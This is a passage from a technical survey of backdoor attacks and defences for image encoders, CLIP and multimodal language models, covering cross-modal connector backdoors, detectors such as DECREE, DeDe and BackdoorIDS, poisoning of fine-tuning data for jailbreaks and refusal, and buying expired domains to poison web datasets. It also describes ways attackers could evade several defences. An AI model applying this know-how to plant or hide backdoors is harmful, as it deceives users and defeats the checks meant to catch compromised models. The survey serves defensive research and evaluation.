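An attacker can also design a backdoor to work across modalities when planting it. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) alters only the connector, the small network between the encoders and the language model. Developers sometimes share connectors as separate files. The connector in LLaVA-1.5 has about 21 million parameters, far less than 1% of the language model's size.

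The attacker trains the connector on one poisoned sample, 49 altered copies of it and 450 clean samples, so that the poisoned ones produce the sentence "This is a backdoor". The attacker then averages the connector's outputs for the poisoned samples to get a target vector. To activate the backdoor through another modality, the attacker computes a small perturbation to an input that moves its vector towards the target, much as an adversarial illusion moves an image's vector towards a sentence's.

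These are the success rates on PandaGPT:

| Planted through | Activated by image | Activated by sound | Activated by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Sound | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |

The sentence never appeared for clean inputs. On ChatBridge, which has a different kind of connector, sound activated an image backdoor 61.0% of the time, and images activated a sound backdoor 89.0% of the time.

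The results in the text column are less realistic than the others because Wang, Bai and colleagues changed the text's embedding directly, and the changed embedding may not match any sentence a person could type. They let the images change by up to 32 colour steps, which is a generous limit, and the table shows the best result within the limits for each pair. The user's prompt also has to match the one from the poisoning stage. The attacker needs control of the connector and copies of the victim's encoder and language model, and so knows the whole system.

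### Independence from both task and modality

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Row on the knowledge scale | Crosses modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Weights and examples of both tasks | Encoder only as described, target class as tested | No, each modality has its own trigger |
| ToBAC, data poisoning | 1% of the fine-tuning data | Task family | Yes, text to image to text |
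| ToBAC, weight tampering | Control of training | Task family | Yes, text to image to text |
| Backdoor infection | Weights, a backdoored model and its trigger | Exact head | Yes, text to image |
| Connector attack | The connector and copies of all other parts | Exact head | Yes, but text only as embeddings |

None of these experiments shows a backdoor independent of both task and modality. To demonstrate one, researchers would have to plant a single backdoor without examples of the victim's task, then activate it through more than one modality on tasks not used to plant it. If the attack targets a pre-trained model, the backdoor should also work after the victim adapts the model. Backdoor infection comes closest to meeting the first two conditions, but its attacker has access to the finished model and computes a new trigger for each image.

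Task-agnostic backdoors are easier to build within one modality. Yun and colleagues planted an untargeted backdoor in an audio model without using any downstream task, and the trigger damaged performance on every task in SUPERB, a speech benchmark. On some tasks, including speech recognition, performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing. *Context is the Key* (2024) attacked a vision model that infers its task from example images. Poisoning several tasks at once produced a backdoor that also worked on tasks the attacker had not poisoned. BadVision disrupted both captioning and question answering through one vision encoder, but its trigger had to be in the image.

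A backdoor trained with several modalities may not use them equally. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) studies "backdoor modality collapse" in image generators, where the backdoor depends mostly on one modality, and notes that most evaluations measure only the combined trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that text triggers were still much stronger than image triggers even after training meant to make the model require both. An attacker who wants to avoid altering images can use text alone. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) uses ordinary words that users might type themselves, but its attacker controls the downstream fine-tuning and therefore knows the task.

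## Tests of defences

Defences built for ordinary classifiers usually search for a backdoor one class at a time. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a widely used example, finds the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the classifier probably has a backdoor that targets it. An encoder outputs features, so it has no classes to search.

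The defender could instead train a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on an encoder whose backdoor targeted the digit 1 in house numbers.

| Task of the scanned classifier | Neural Cleanse (flags above 2) | ABS (flags above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.18 | 1.00 |
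| STL10 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |

The scanners found the backdoor only in the classifier whose task included the attacker's target class. Defenders who scan classifiers therefore have to guess the target class. The attacker had a similar problem, because the attack required guessing the victim's task.

Another approach is to train a detector on thousands of clean and backdoored models. Feng and colleagues note that one such method needs 2,048 of each, and that making one backdoored contrastive encoder can take 48 hours. At that rate, making all the backdoored encoders on a single machine would take about 11 years.

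### Searching an encoder for its trigger

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, searches for a cluster of features instead of a class. BadEncoder makes the features of triggered images nearly identical. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between images from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored CIFAR-10 encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean one.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE reconstructs one. It uses a pattern t and a mask a, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, to make altered images x′ = (1 − a)x + at. Gradient descent then looks for

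$$\min_{a,t}\|a\|_1\quad\text{such that}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)\ge c$$

where N is the number of images and c is a high similarity. The norm adds up the mask's values, so it measures how much of the image the pattern covers. Any encoder gives identical features if the pattern covers everything, because the images are then identical. A backdoored encoder needs only a small pattern. When Jin and colleagues reproduced DECREE, they set c to 0.99 and flagged an encoder if the pattern covered less than 10% of the image. BadEncoder's default square covers 9.8%.

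Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, including CLIP models, and reported consistently high detection accuracy, even without the pre-training data. The attacks they tested used fixed triggers, such as patches, and were not designed to evade DECREE.

Five of DECREE's developers later helped to build DRUPE, an attack designed to evade detection. It scatters triggered images across the region of the target class, so they don't form a tight cluster that DECREE could find. Hou, Li and Yao (2024) report in *DeDe* that DECREE detected BadEncoder and a CLIP backdoor but missed DRUPE. They also consider DECREE unsuitable for triggers that aren't patches. It searches for a small covered area, which is a poor way to find a faint pattern spread over the whole image. BadVision's adversarial training also makes this kind of search harder.

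Better searches may not be enough, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a defender who can read every weight cannot detect some backdoors in simple networks.

### Reconstructing the image from its features

A defender can also leave the encoder unchanged and check each incoming image. DeDe does this with a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct an image from its features. If the encoder gives a triggered photo of a cat the features of an aeroplane, the decoder should produce an image unlike the cat.

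Features discard much of an image's detail, so even a clean photo is hard to recover from them. DeDe therefore also gives the decoder a few small visible pieces of the original, which supply colour and texture:

1. Hide about 90% of each training image and train the decoder to restore the whole image from its features and the visible pieces.
2. For a new image, hide more of it, about 99%, so that the decoder depends mainly on the features.
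3. Measure the squared difference between the reconstruction and the image, and flag the image if it exceeds 1.5 times the average training error.

The decoder can learn from unlabelled public images. The table shows results for decoders trained on images like those used to plant the backdoor, and for decoders trained on STL10, an unrelated collection. AUC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher error than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

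| Attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | AUC | AUC with STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| CTRL | 87.2% | 12.8% | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| DRUPE | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.997 | 0.976 |
| Carlini and Terzis's CLIP backdoor | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BadCLIP | 85.0% | 14.9% | 0.925 | 0.798 |

DeDe handles DRUPE well because it doesn't depend on a cluster. In every row, though, the first two percentages add up to almost exactly 100%. A threshold of 1.5 times the training error would be unlikely to make the two error rates so nearly equal. The threshold was probably chosen using the test images' true labels, which a defender wouldn't have. The AUC is a safer figure because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

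DeDe did less well in later tests by other groups. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on BadCLIP with a Vision Transformer, DeDe caught 55.1% of triggered images while flagging 28.0% of clean ones. Hou and colleagues had reported 72.1% at almost the same false-alarm rate, also with the decoder trained on STL10. On BadVision, DeDe caught only 7% of triggered images.

None of these attackers trained against the decoder. An attacker who did could aim for target features that the decoder still turns into something close to the original photo, though this would limit how much the two images could differ.

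### Masking an image step by step

BackdoorIDS, published in March 2026, checks an image using only the image and the suspicious encoder. It relies on a trigger dominating the encoder's attention. As more of a triggered image is hidden, its features hardly change until enough of the trigger is covered, when the encoder suddenly responds to the real content. The features of a clean image change more gradually.

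1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and hide them one after another in random order, keeping a copy of the image at each stage.
2. Discard the last quarter of the sequence, where so little is visible that even a clean image's features change abruptly.
3. Run the remaining copies through the encoder.
4. Compute the average cosine distance between the features of the first five copies and multiply it by a constant, 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. The result is the clustering radius.
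5. Group the features with DBSCAN, a method that joins points into a cluster when enough of them lie within the radius of one another.
6. Flag the image if there is more than one cluster.

Suppose the first five copies of a clean photo are 0.002 apart on average. Multiplying by a constant of 50 gives a radius of 0.1, and a sequence that drifts in small steps stays in one cluster. If a trigger keeps the first five copies within 0.0002 of one another, the radius is at most 0.01, and a jump of 0.3 when the trigger stops working splits the sequence in two. The radius is based on the image's own early copies, so the defender needs no collection of clean images.

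Huang, Li and colleagues put triggers on 5% of the test images. In the table's clean score, a clean image counts as an error if BackdoorIDS flags it.

| Attack and model | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Attack success, before and after | Clean score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5%, 4.5% | 79.1%, 65.7% |
| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1%, 7.6% | 75.0%, 56.0% |
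| BadCLIP, CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6%, 6.9% | 57.5%, 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ViT | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100.0%, 4.1% | 61.4%, 46.9% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0%, 3.0% | 85.3, 68.7 (CIDEr) |

BackdoorIDS caught far more images with BadVision triggers than DeDe did, and it detected both patches and faint triggers that cover the whole image. Its results on DRUPE were weaker, but about half of the triggered images it missed did not activate the backdoor.

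False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If a service received 10,000 images, ten of them with a trigger, then at the rates for the CLIP ViT, BackdoorIDS would catch nine or ten of the triggered images and also flag about 2,570 clean ones. A coarser grid of 8 × 8 patches lowered the false-alarm rate on this model from 25.8% to 6.7%, which would still mean about 670 false alarms, and it caught only 86.4% of triggered images. With LLaVA, BackdoorIDS also took 3.2 seconds to check an image, in addition to the 9.9 seconds the model took to answer.

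Huang, Li and colleagues tested noise and compression but not an attacker who knew about the method. BackdoorIDS could no longer recognise triggered images on the CLIP ViT when JPEG quality was below 40. This would help an attacker if the trigger survived the compression. An attacker could evade the check more directly by training the backdoor on partly hidden triggers, so that its effect fades gradually and leaves no jump. Whether such a backdoor would stay reliable is untested.

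### Comparing the encoder with clean ones

Defenders who have another encoder they trust can use MIMIC to retrain the suspicious one. In the version that Jin and colleagues implemented, the clean encoder is the teacher and the suspicious one is the student. The student is trained to match the teacher's final features and to respond most strongly in the same places as the teacher at several middle layers. Layers get more weight if their outputs have high mutual information with the final features, meaning that knowing one tells you a lot about the other.

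*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the suspicious encoder and uses trusted ones to check its output. It comes from the group that built the Noisy Alignment attack and is based on the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that large, separately trained models come to represent the world in similar ways. If Meta's DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP2 both give an image dog-like features and the suspicious encoder gives it truck-like ones, the suspicious encoder has probably been manipulated.

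The features of different encoders have different lengths and meanings, so a program can't compare them directly. A trained transformer first converts them into comparable vectors, h_s for the suspicious encoder and h₁ to h_K for the K references. It then computes an energy E, which is low when they agree:

$$-E=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h_s,h_k)+\beta$$

where α and β are learned constants. For each training image, the network sees one correct combination of features and four mismatched ones, in which some features come from a different image, and learns to tell them apart. It needs no labels or triggered examples.

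Chen, Dong and colleagues proved that, for an ideal energy function, the average energy of mismatched combinations exceeds that of matched ones by at least the mutual information between the suspicious encoder's features and the references'. If this gap is γ and the energies vary around their averages by an amount governed by κ, then

$$\text{AUC}\ge 1-2\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

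A gap of 4κ guarantees an AUC of 0.73, and a gap of 6κ guarantees 0.98. The mismatched features in the theorem come from a randomly chosen image. An attacker could deliberately choose features that disagree less with the references, so the bound isn't a guarantee against backdoors.

Detection alone does not give the victim a correct prediction for a flagged image. Chen, Dong and colleagues tried to repair triggered features by adjusting them until DeDe's decoder could reconstruct the image. This could stop the attack, but the classifier never labelled more than 0.20% of the triggered images correctly. The decoder's error indicates that the features are wrong, but not what the correct features are.

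The Platonic Defense therefore trains a second network to restore features. The network learns to remove random noise added to clean features, using the reference features as a guide. At test time, it moves the suspicious features in 20 steps towards values that fit the references.

The main tests used DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as references. With seven backdoors planted in a DINO encoder, repair cut the average attack success rate on ImageNet from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.5%. Noisy Alignment was harder to remove and still succeeded 18.2% of the time, but training the detector and the repair network together cut this to 4.2%. With two backdoors in CLIP, the attacks never succeeded after repair, and accuracy was 64.0% on clean images and 54.8% on triggered ones.

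This study included an attacker who knows the defence, unlike the DeDe and BackdoorIDS tests. The attacker can access the references and corrupts some of them. This test used four references. The additions were AIMv2, which learned partly by predicting image patches, and features extracted from a vision-language model with the VLM2Vec method.

| Corrupted references | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success |
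|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| All except SigLIP2 | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The defence's success depends more on which references the attacker corrupts than on how many. It held up fairly well with three corrupted references as long as SigLIP2 was clean, but failed when the attacker controlled both of the references used in the main tests. The repair network evidently relies heavily on SigLIP2, so protection doesn't grow in proportion to the number of references.

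An attacker would find it hard to plant backdoors in the official copies of Meta's and Google's models. The corrupted references also ruined accuracy on clean images (4.3% with DINOv2 and SigLIP2), which a victim would notice. A more practical attack might use a trigger that is also an adversarial perturbation against the references, since their weights are public. Pulfer and colleagues found that such perturbations usually transfer poorly between model families, but an attacker could optimise the trigger against all the references at once.

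A victim who has trusted copies of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 could use one of them instead of the suspicious encoder. The defence is therefore useful only when the suspicious encoder is worth keeping, perhaps because it performs well in a specialised field. The trusted encoders are likely to be weakest in that field, and the experiments did not test this case because they used ordinary ImageNet photos.

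### Repairing CLIP and patching after an incident

*CleanCLIP* removes backdoors by fine-tuning a CLIP model on clean image-text pairs. It supplements the usual loss with a contrastive loss within each modality, which compares images with images and texts with texts. This makes the encoder learn about each image independently of its caption, which weakens the link between a trigger and the attacker's caption.

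BadCLIP is designed to withstand fine-tuning. Its backdoor needs only small changes to the weights, so fine-tuning has less to undo. Hou and colleagues report that the attack still succeeds against CleanCLIP's fine-tuning.

*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) returns to searching over classes. It checks CLIP models after prompt tuning, in which the victim trains a small network that adjusts the text descriptions of the classes. The adapted model has a list of classes again, so the defender can test each one. For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint, image-wide perturbation that makes the model assign unrelated, unlabelled images to that class. It then scores the class by how often the perturbation succeeds and by how large the margin is.

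The method detected 94% of poisoned models after one pass over 1,000 images. *CLIP-Inspector* also explains that a subtle backdoor can be effective in these models because the small network amplifies a tiny change in the image's features into a large change in the class descriptions. The method has not been tested on triggers that are natural objects or concepts. It works less well when classes are very similar, and it produces some false positives.

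Other defenders learn of a backdoor only when it causes a mistake. *Mudjacking* starts from one such misclassified input and uses gradient descent to change the encoder until the input gets suitable features, while other inputs keep theirs. The misclassified input gives the defender an example of the trigger, which is close to what Kaneko's theorem assumes. It also makes the repair much easier than a blind search, but at least one attack has to succeed first. *Mudjacking* tests 13 attacks adapted to the defence, an unusually large number in this literature, alongside five existing ones. The patch can only address a backdoor that someone has noticed, so an encoder with several triggers could need several patches.

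### Seven defences against a dormant backdoor

The defences so far were mostly tested on backdoors that were already active when the defender checked for them. Jin and colleagues tested seven defences on Poison-then-Hide, whose backdoor becomes active only after fine-tuning. In the main tests, the victim used a ResNet-50 to sort aerial photos into 45 classes, and the trigger succeeded 87.1% of the time after fine-tuning. In the table, "released" models are the attacker's published encoders, and "fine-tuned" models are the victim's finished classifiers.

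| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a class with an unusually small trigger | Flagged 0 of 5 released and 1 of 5 fine-tuned models |
| DECREE | Looks for a small pattern that makes features similar | Flagged none |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes parts that respond little to clean images | 20.1% attack success, then 47.6% after more fine-tuning |
| MIMIC | Retrains the encoder to match a clean one | At most 3.8% attack success, then 6.7% to 47.5% after fine-tuning |
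| MARTINI | Reconstructs triggers and trains against them | 99.9% attack success, then 81.5% after fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Filters images by reconstruction error | Rejected 79% of clean images |
| CLIP-Inspector | Searches over CLIP's classes and repairs the model | Flagged 5 of 5 CLIP models, 2.2% attack success |

Neural Cleanse's single detection was probably luck, because the attacker's class was not among the five it ranked as most suspicious. Its search also makes little sense on the released models, which could barely classify aerial photos before fine-tuning.

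Fine-Pruning can appear to work if the defender measures attack success too early. When applied to a finished classifier, it cut attack success to 20.1% but also cut accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%. Fine-tuning again to recover the lost accuracy raised attack success to 47.6%. Pruning the released encoder before fine-tuning left attack success at 60.5%.

MIMIC's results depend on the quality of its reference and on when the victim applies the defence. With a truly clean reference, attack success after further fine-tuning was 19.9% if the victim applied MIMIC to the released encoder and 6.7% if they applied it to the finished classifier. With a pruned copy of the backdoored model as the reference, the rates were 47.5% and 25.1%. The 6.7% rate is a large improvement on 87.1%, although Jin and colleagues count MIMIC among the failures. However, a victim with a truly clean encoder may not need MIMIC,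 since they could fine-tune that encoder instead.

DeDe lowered the ordinary attack success rate to 17.7%, mainly by rejecting most images of every kind. The attack succeeded on 95.6% of the images DeDe accepted. On CLIP, DeDe similarly rejected 89% of clean images, and the attack succeeded on 66.0% of the images it accepted.

Of the seven defences, only CLIP-Inspector both detected and removed the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy. The repaired models classified 95.1% of clean photos correctly, and attack success fell to 2.2%, which is chance level for 45 classes. CLIP-Inspector's search probably suits this attack because Poison-then-Hide's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, the kind CLIP-Inspector reconstructs, while DECREE and Neural Cleanse look for compact triggers.

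That success has limits. Jin and colleagues had to adapt the method from prompt tuning to full fine-tuning. They don't report how many clean CLIP models it would have flagged, or the attack success rate after further fine-tuning, which undid the repairs made by Fine-Pruning and MIMIC. Users of DINOv2 or a ResNet can't use the method.

The attacker in these tests did not adapt to any of the seven defences, and Poison-then-Hide's hiding stage isn't aimed at any particular detector. An attacker who knew that a victim would run CLIP-Inspector might do better against it, for example by including CLIP-Inspector's search in the attack's training. BadVision similarly includes its own search for competing triggers in training. The six failures are therefore stronger evidence than the one success, because those defences failed even against an attack that wasn't adapted to them.

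### Training encoders to resist perturbations

Backdoor scanners can't stop ordinary adversarial perturbations, because these work on encoders that nobody has tampered with. The most direct defence against them is to fine-tune the encoder on adversarially perturbed images.

TeCoA (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) applies adversarial training to CLIP using labelled images. At each step, it searches for the perturbation that most reduces the match between an image and the text for its correct class, then trains the encoder to restore the match. This makes the encoder more robust, but also adapts it to the classes in the labelled set.

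FARE, introduced by Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues in 2024, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy f₀ of the original encoder and trains f to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

averaged over images. The inner maximisation is essentially the task-agnostic attack that pushes an image away from its own features. Training then pulls the attacked features back to where the original encoder put the clean image. No perturbation is one of the options for δ, so the same loss also keeps clean features near their old values.

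This helps anyone who already has a head trained on the original encoder. If the loss for an image is d², every attacked version has features within a distance d of f₀(x). A linear head's prediction then can't change if f₀(x) is more than d from the nearest decision boundary, by the same argument as Nern and colleagues' margin theorem. As with that theorem, the defender can only estimate d.

TeCoA and FARE both reduce clean performance, as adversarial training did in Xing and colleagues' experiments. TeCoA tends to lose more on tasks unlike its training set, while FARE keeps more of CLIP's general abilities because it is trained to match the original features. The trade-off is harder to avoid with larger perturbation budgets, because the encoder must treat more images as equivalent.

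Publishing a robust encoder can also help attackers, since Mei and colleagues' perturbations transferred better when they computed them on one.

The Platonic Defense is designed to protect an encoder without retraining it. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested it on five adversarial attacks, which left the undefended model with an average accuracy of 0.4%. Repairing the features raised the average to 63.7%, with a range of 53.8% to 75.0% across the attacks, compared with 78.6% on clean images. The paper reports a remaining attack success of 36.3%, but this is the total error rate, and the model already misclassified 21.4% of clean images.

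DINOv2 serves as a reference here, and perturbations transfer poorly between encoder families, which probably explains much of the recovery. An attack computed on one encoder often leaves DINOv2 and SigLIP2 with usable features. The study tested attackers who know the defence only for backdoors, so the 63.7% may not hold against an attacker who computes one perturbation jointly against the suspicious encoder and its references.

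### Multimodal encoders and purification

Encoders for many modalities take a lot of compute to retrain. In May 2025, Liao, Ren and colleagues, who had shown how fragile ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind are, proposed a defence that needs less. Their method, which they call calibration, keeps the encoder frozen and trains a small head for each modality on attacked inputs, so that the head moves the features of those inputs back towards the correct ones. The head can't recover information that the encoder has already lost, but the attack may leave enough of the original content in the features for the head to use.

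When the encoder is frozen, the choice of attack in the test is especially important. A perturbation computed on the public encoder alone doesn't account for the new head. An attacker who has both the encoder and the head can compute the gradient through them and search for a perturbation that the head doesn't correct. Keeping the head secret prevents that search, but may not protect against an attacker who trains a similar head.

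In November 2025, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues proposed removing adversarial illusions from an image before it reaches ImageBind. Their defence passes the image through a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like. The model produces several reconstructions, and the system combines the results. The reconstructions tend to lose the precise pattern of small changes that an illusion depends on, but they mostly keep the visible content. The method needs no knowledge of the victim's task, so the same defence can protect every application that uses the encoder.

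Purification also has to be tested against an attacker who plans for it. In Belousov and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, JPEG compression largely undid a plain PGD attack but not SIA, which averages its gradients over many transformed copies of the image. An attacker could also average gradients over many reconstructions from the generative model. This would take more computation, and the random sampling would make the gradients noisier, but neither problem rules out the attack.

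## Independent audits and evidence from released models and web data

Most of the results so far come from people testing attacks or defences they designed themselves. Two newer studies rebuilt other groups' backdoors and compared them under common conditions. Other researchers have looked for poisoned data on the web and for backdoors in models already in use.

### One backdoored CLIP, several uses

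A company that downloads CLIP can train a head on its image features, search photos by text, reorder a shortlist of search results (reranking) or pick the best of several generated images. Papers that introduce attacks usually test only one or two of these uses. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) rebuilt five CLIP backdoors, froze each backdoored model and varied only how it was used. They call their method Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation (DIFE).

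For each use of CLIP, DIFE specifies which outputs the application reads, how a trigger could enter, and what counts as success. If the trigger can't enter, DIFE marks the combination "not applicable" instead of recording a success rate of zero. For example, a trigger word can't affect a classifier that reads only image features.

Xiang and colleagues tested five backdoor attacks, including BadEncoder, Carlini and Terzis's poisoning attack, Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, and ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons training captions. The fifth, by Bai and colleagues, is also called BadCLIP but combines an image trigger with a specially trained prompt. Xiang and colleagues started every model from OpenAI's weights and ran the main tests on CIFAR-10, where a trigger with no effect would still succeed about 10% of the time in classification.

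| Backdoor | Zero-shot classification | Head on frozen image features | Image-text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% |
| Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.01% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 9.71% | Not applicable | 0.09% |
| Bai and colleagues' BadCLIP | 9.73% | 100.00% | 0.10% |

The first three backdoors worked equally well with and without a trained head, whereas Carlini and Terzis found that some of theirs stopped working under a linear head. However, they trained their models from scratch, while the models here were already trained when the poisoning began. The BadEncoder result also counts against Liu and Zhang's suggestion that CLIP has too little capacity for that backdoor, since the CLIP model here is smaller than LLaVA's and kept 97.6% clean accuracy.

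Xiang and colleagues swapped encoders between clean and backdoored models to find which encoder contained each backdoor. With BadEncoder's poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, the attack succeeded 99.98% of the time. With a clean image encoder and the backdoored model's text encoder, the rate was 9.88%, the same as for a clean model. The other two attacks followed the same pattern, so replacing only the text encoder would not remove the backdoor.

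The near-zero retrieval figures are harder to interpret. Zero-shot classification also compares images with sentences, and in that test the trigger almost always pulled images to the target class. A text search for that class should therefore rank triggered photos highly if the collection contains any. A further retrieval test on COCO, a set of captioned photos, used the string "xbtd" in the search text as the trigger. A backdoor that responds to an image patch should not respond to that string. By DIFE's own rules, "not applicable" might describe the results better than zero, and they don't show that image search is safe from these backdoors.

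Bai and colleagues' backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with both the prompt and the trigger, but only about 10% of the time when either was replaced by a clean version. Its 100% success with a head on image features is therefore puzzling, because such a head doesn't use a prompt. The paper also lists downstream classification with the prompt as this attack's original test, so the 100% figure may come from that test.

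ToxicTextCLIP remained weak even after Xiang and colleagues tuned it. The best version ranked the target in the top five results 21.5% of the time in the attack's own test, up from 7.5%, but adding the trigger to a search query still made the target less likely to rank first. Poisoned captions evidently don't necessarily produce a text encoder that responds to a trigger.

The DIFE paper also introduces BadTextTower, an attack that alters only the text encoder. Adding "xbtd" to a query raised the share of COCO searches that ranked the target first by 52.5 percentage points. The increase was 89.0 points when CLIP reranked ten candidates and 75.2 points when CLIP picked among generated images. Applications that used only the image encoder were almost unaffected. DIFE is not a fully independent audit, because the paper also uses it to promote a new attack. It also covers only one CLIP architecture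 and does not cover fine-tuning by the victim.

### Text and image triggers under the same conditions

*BackdoorVLM* compares 12 ways of poisoning the data used to fine-tune a vision-language model. The tests used LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters, and poisoned about 1% of the data. The attacks aimed at five behaviours:

- Targeted refusal makes the model refuse to answer.
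- Malicious injection adds the attacker's text to a normal answer.
- A jailbreak makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- Concept substitution replaces one object or idea with another in the answer.
- Perceptual hijack makes the model describe an image that the attacker chose, as in BadVision.

The table gives success rates for three simple triggers, with LLaVA first and Qwen second.

| Behaviour | Text trigger | Image patch | Blended picture |
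|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100.0%, 99.9% | 0.0%, 5.2% | 97.3%, 64.3% |
| Malicious injection | 100.0%, 100.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 93.5%, 29.9% |
| Jailbreak | 99.7%, 100.0% | 32.3%, 37.2% | 95.4%, 69.0% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0%, 77.5% | 17.1%, 19.9% | 70.2%, 36.3% |
| Perceptual hijack | 98.4%, 99.0% | 0.6%, 3.0% | 93.8%, 72.2% |

The patch's 32.3% compliance rate in the jailbreak row isn't evidence of a working backdoor, because LLaVA already complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning.

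In one attack, LLaVA was trained on a text trigger and an image trigger together. The text trigger alone then caused refusal 100% of the time, while the image trigger alone never did. An attacker who controls only the image at test time therefore can't assume that training on both triggers will help.

The patch failed when only 1% of the data was poisoned. With 5% poisoned, it made LLaVA refuse 99.3% of the time. The same trigger can therefore appear useless in one study and nearly perfect in another, depending on the poisoning rate.

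These tests provide little evidence about shared encoders, because the vision encoder stayed frozen and the backdoor had to form in the language model or the layer connecting it to the encoder. In a smaller set of tests, only LLaVA's vision encoder was trained, with 5% of the data poisoned. The patch caused refusal 99.8% of the time and perceptual hijack 85.6%, but concept substitution only 41.4%. Replacing one idea while leaving the rest of an answer intact seems to require finer control than an altered encoder easily gives.

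In the same comparison, BadVision succeeded 52.7% of the time, far below the roughly 100% that Liu and Zhang reported. *BackdoorVLM* gave every method the same image trigger, while BadVision normally computes its own trigger before altering the encoder. The lower rate may therefore reflect how much BadVision depends on computing its own trigger.

### Buying a place in the training data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could get poisoned images into pre-training data, a step that poisoning experiments skip. Publishers of large image datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the listed domains have since expired, so anyone who buys one can serve new images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

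Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and what they cost. Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million image-caption pairs, would have cost at most \$60 a year. That share is about 40,000 images, more than the upper estimate of 30,000 poisoned pairs for a dataset the size of CLIP's. New datasets are also vulnerable because domains can expire during collection. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than \$1,000.

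The attack works only if people still download the images. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. By this measure, they could have poisoned over 800 downloads in six months. They served no images, so nobody received poisoned data.

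Someone who buys a domain controls its images but can't edit their captions. An attacker who wants the target "basketball" therefore needs domains whose images already have captions about basketball. The attacker can then replace those images with unrelated photos that contain the trigger, which is close to Carlini and Terzis's method. The \$60 estimate doesn't account for the need to find domains with matching captions.

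Carlini and colleagues tested a simpler attack under this restriction. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, all from domains they could have bought for \$1,000 in total, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model assigned a chosen picture to the attacker's class in 60% of attempts. In another test, the attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. These attacks affect particular pictures and have no reusable trigger, so the results don't show how many images a backdoor would need at this scale.

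### What dataset publishers changed

The most direct defence is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. A downloader can then discard any image whose hash doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. However, three datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

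The check also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images originally in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, so a strict check would reject 62% of the images still online. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) raises the same problem for LAION's largest English set. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

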